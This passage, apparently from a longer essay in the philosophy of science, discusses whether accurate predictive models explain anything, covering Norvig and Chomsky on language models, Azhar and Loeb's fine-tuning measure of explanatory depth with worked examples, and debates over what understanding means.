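Norvig accepts that equally accurate descriptions can differ in how much insight they give. His example is the number of handshakes when every judge on the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other. A table can list the answers for up to nine judges, and the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same answers. If Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would give 45 handshakes, but the table would have no entry.

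The harvest forecaster succeeds because fertiliser carries information about the harvest, so the model has got something right, as Norvig would expect. Chomsky's complaint also applies, because that success does not reveal what produces a harvest. Language models have become far more accurate since 2011, which strengthens Norvig's case that statistical methods can capture the facts of language. Their accuracy alone cannot show whether people produce sentences the same way.

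### Measuring explanatory depth

Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, try to measure one aspect of the quality of an explanation. Physicists are suspicious of a model that matches an observation only if its parameters have very precise values. Azhar and Loeb argue that such a model gives a shallow explanation. For each parameter, they calculate

G = log₁₀(range of values the parameter could take / range that leaves the observation roughly unchanged)

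The depth of an explanation with n parameters is

D = 1 / [(1 + G₁) × (1 + G₂) × … × (1 + Gₙ)]

The maximum depth is 1, which means that no parameter needs fine-tuning. If a model has one parameter and only a tenth of that parameter's possible range fits the observation, G is 1 and the depth is 0.5. A second parameter of the same kind reduces the depth to 0.25. An added parameter leaves the depth unchanged only if the observation is not sensitive to it.

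Azhar and Loeb's main example is that space is very nearly flat. In the big-bang model of the early 1970s, this required the density of the early universe to be right to about one part in 10⁵², which gives a depth of about 0.02. If the universe first went through a long enough period of inflation, or extremely rapid expansion, almost any starting density leads to nearly flat space, and the depth is close to 1.

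Their statistical example shows the effect of adding a parameter. They drew random numbers from an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily less likely, and compared two models of its shape:

exp(−λ₁x) and exp(−λ₁x − λ₂x²)

The smaller model has the true form. Azhar and Loeb set the possible range of each parameter at 1, and each model had to account for the averages of x and x², within sampling error. In one run with 100 numbers, the smaller model had a depth of 0.538, which means that λ₁ could vary over a range of about 0.14 and still fit. The larger model had a depth of 0.312, because λ₂ also had to lie within a narrow range. In eight of the 12 runs, the larger model had no solution.

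Forster and Sober valued simplicity because it helps a theory predict, whereas Azhar and Loeb count an extra parameter against a model for reasons to do with explanation. But their measure doesn't penalise every large model. In a model with a thousand tiny effects, changing any one coefficient might make no noticeable difference to the observation. Its depth would then be 1, even if changing all the coefficients together would make a large difference.

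Depth also depends on how precise the observations are. With 10 million random numbers instead of 100, the smaller model's depth in the same run fell to 0.228, although the model still had the true form. Azhar and Loeb therefore recommend using depth mainly to compare explanations of the same observations.

Even then, a false explanation can score higher than the true one. Suppose any coefficient could lie between 0 and 2, and we observe that farms using one unit each of fertiliser and water have an average harvest between 0.9 and 1.1. The forecaster's single coefficient can range from 0.9 to 1.1, so the depth is 0.5. In the true equation, each coefficient can range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the depth is 0.25. If the observations also included a trial of fertiliser alone, the forecaster's model would not fit them and would no longer count as an explanation. We can therefore use depth to compare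 models that fit the chosen observations, but not to tell which of them is true.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes are about facts. Chomsky and Norvig disagree about whether people use probabilities when they speak and listen, which psychologists can investigate. Chirimuuta claims that simple models of these brain areas cannot match the networks. That would be wrong if someone found a short formula that predicted responses to natural scenes equally well. Northcott claims that putting prediction first is the better route to explanation. This claim is partly historical, and testing it would take a broader survey of successes and failures than his two main case studies.

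Other disputes are mostly about what "understanding" or "explanation" means. Chirimuuta and her opponents can agree on everything the population vector algorithm gets right and wrong and still disagree about whether it gives understanding. Sullivan and Jensen both think accurate predictions leave questions about causes open, but Sullivan treats evidence about causes as part of the link between model and world, while Jensen treats it as separate. The argument over whether Centaur "captures" human cognition is also partly about the meaning of a word, since its critics mostly accept that it predicts people's next choices well.

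Hempel and Oppenheim held that explaining an event means showing why it was to be expected, which would make it easier for an accurate network to count as explanatory. Chirimuuta objects that knowing what to expect is different from knowing why it happens. She also rejects some neuroscientists' proposal to define understanding as the ability to predict and control. Even by that definition, the harvest forecaster would not fully understand harvests, because anyone who tried to control them with fertiliser alone would get the wrong result.

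Chirimuuta's paper ends with the question of whether scientists should keep using models they can understand when other models are more useful. The answer depends on how much scientists value understanding for its own sake, so neither better data nor an agreed definition would settle it.
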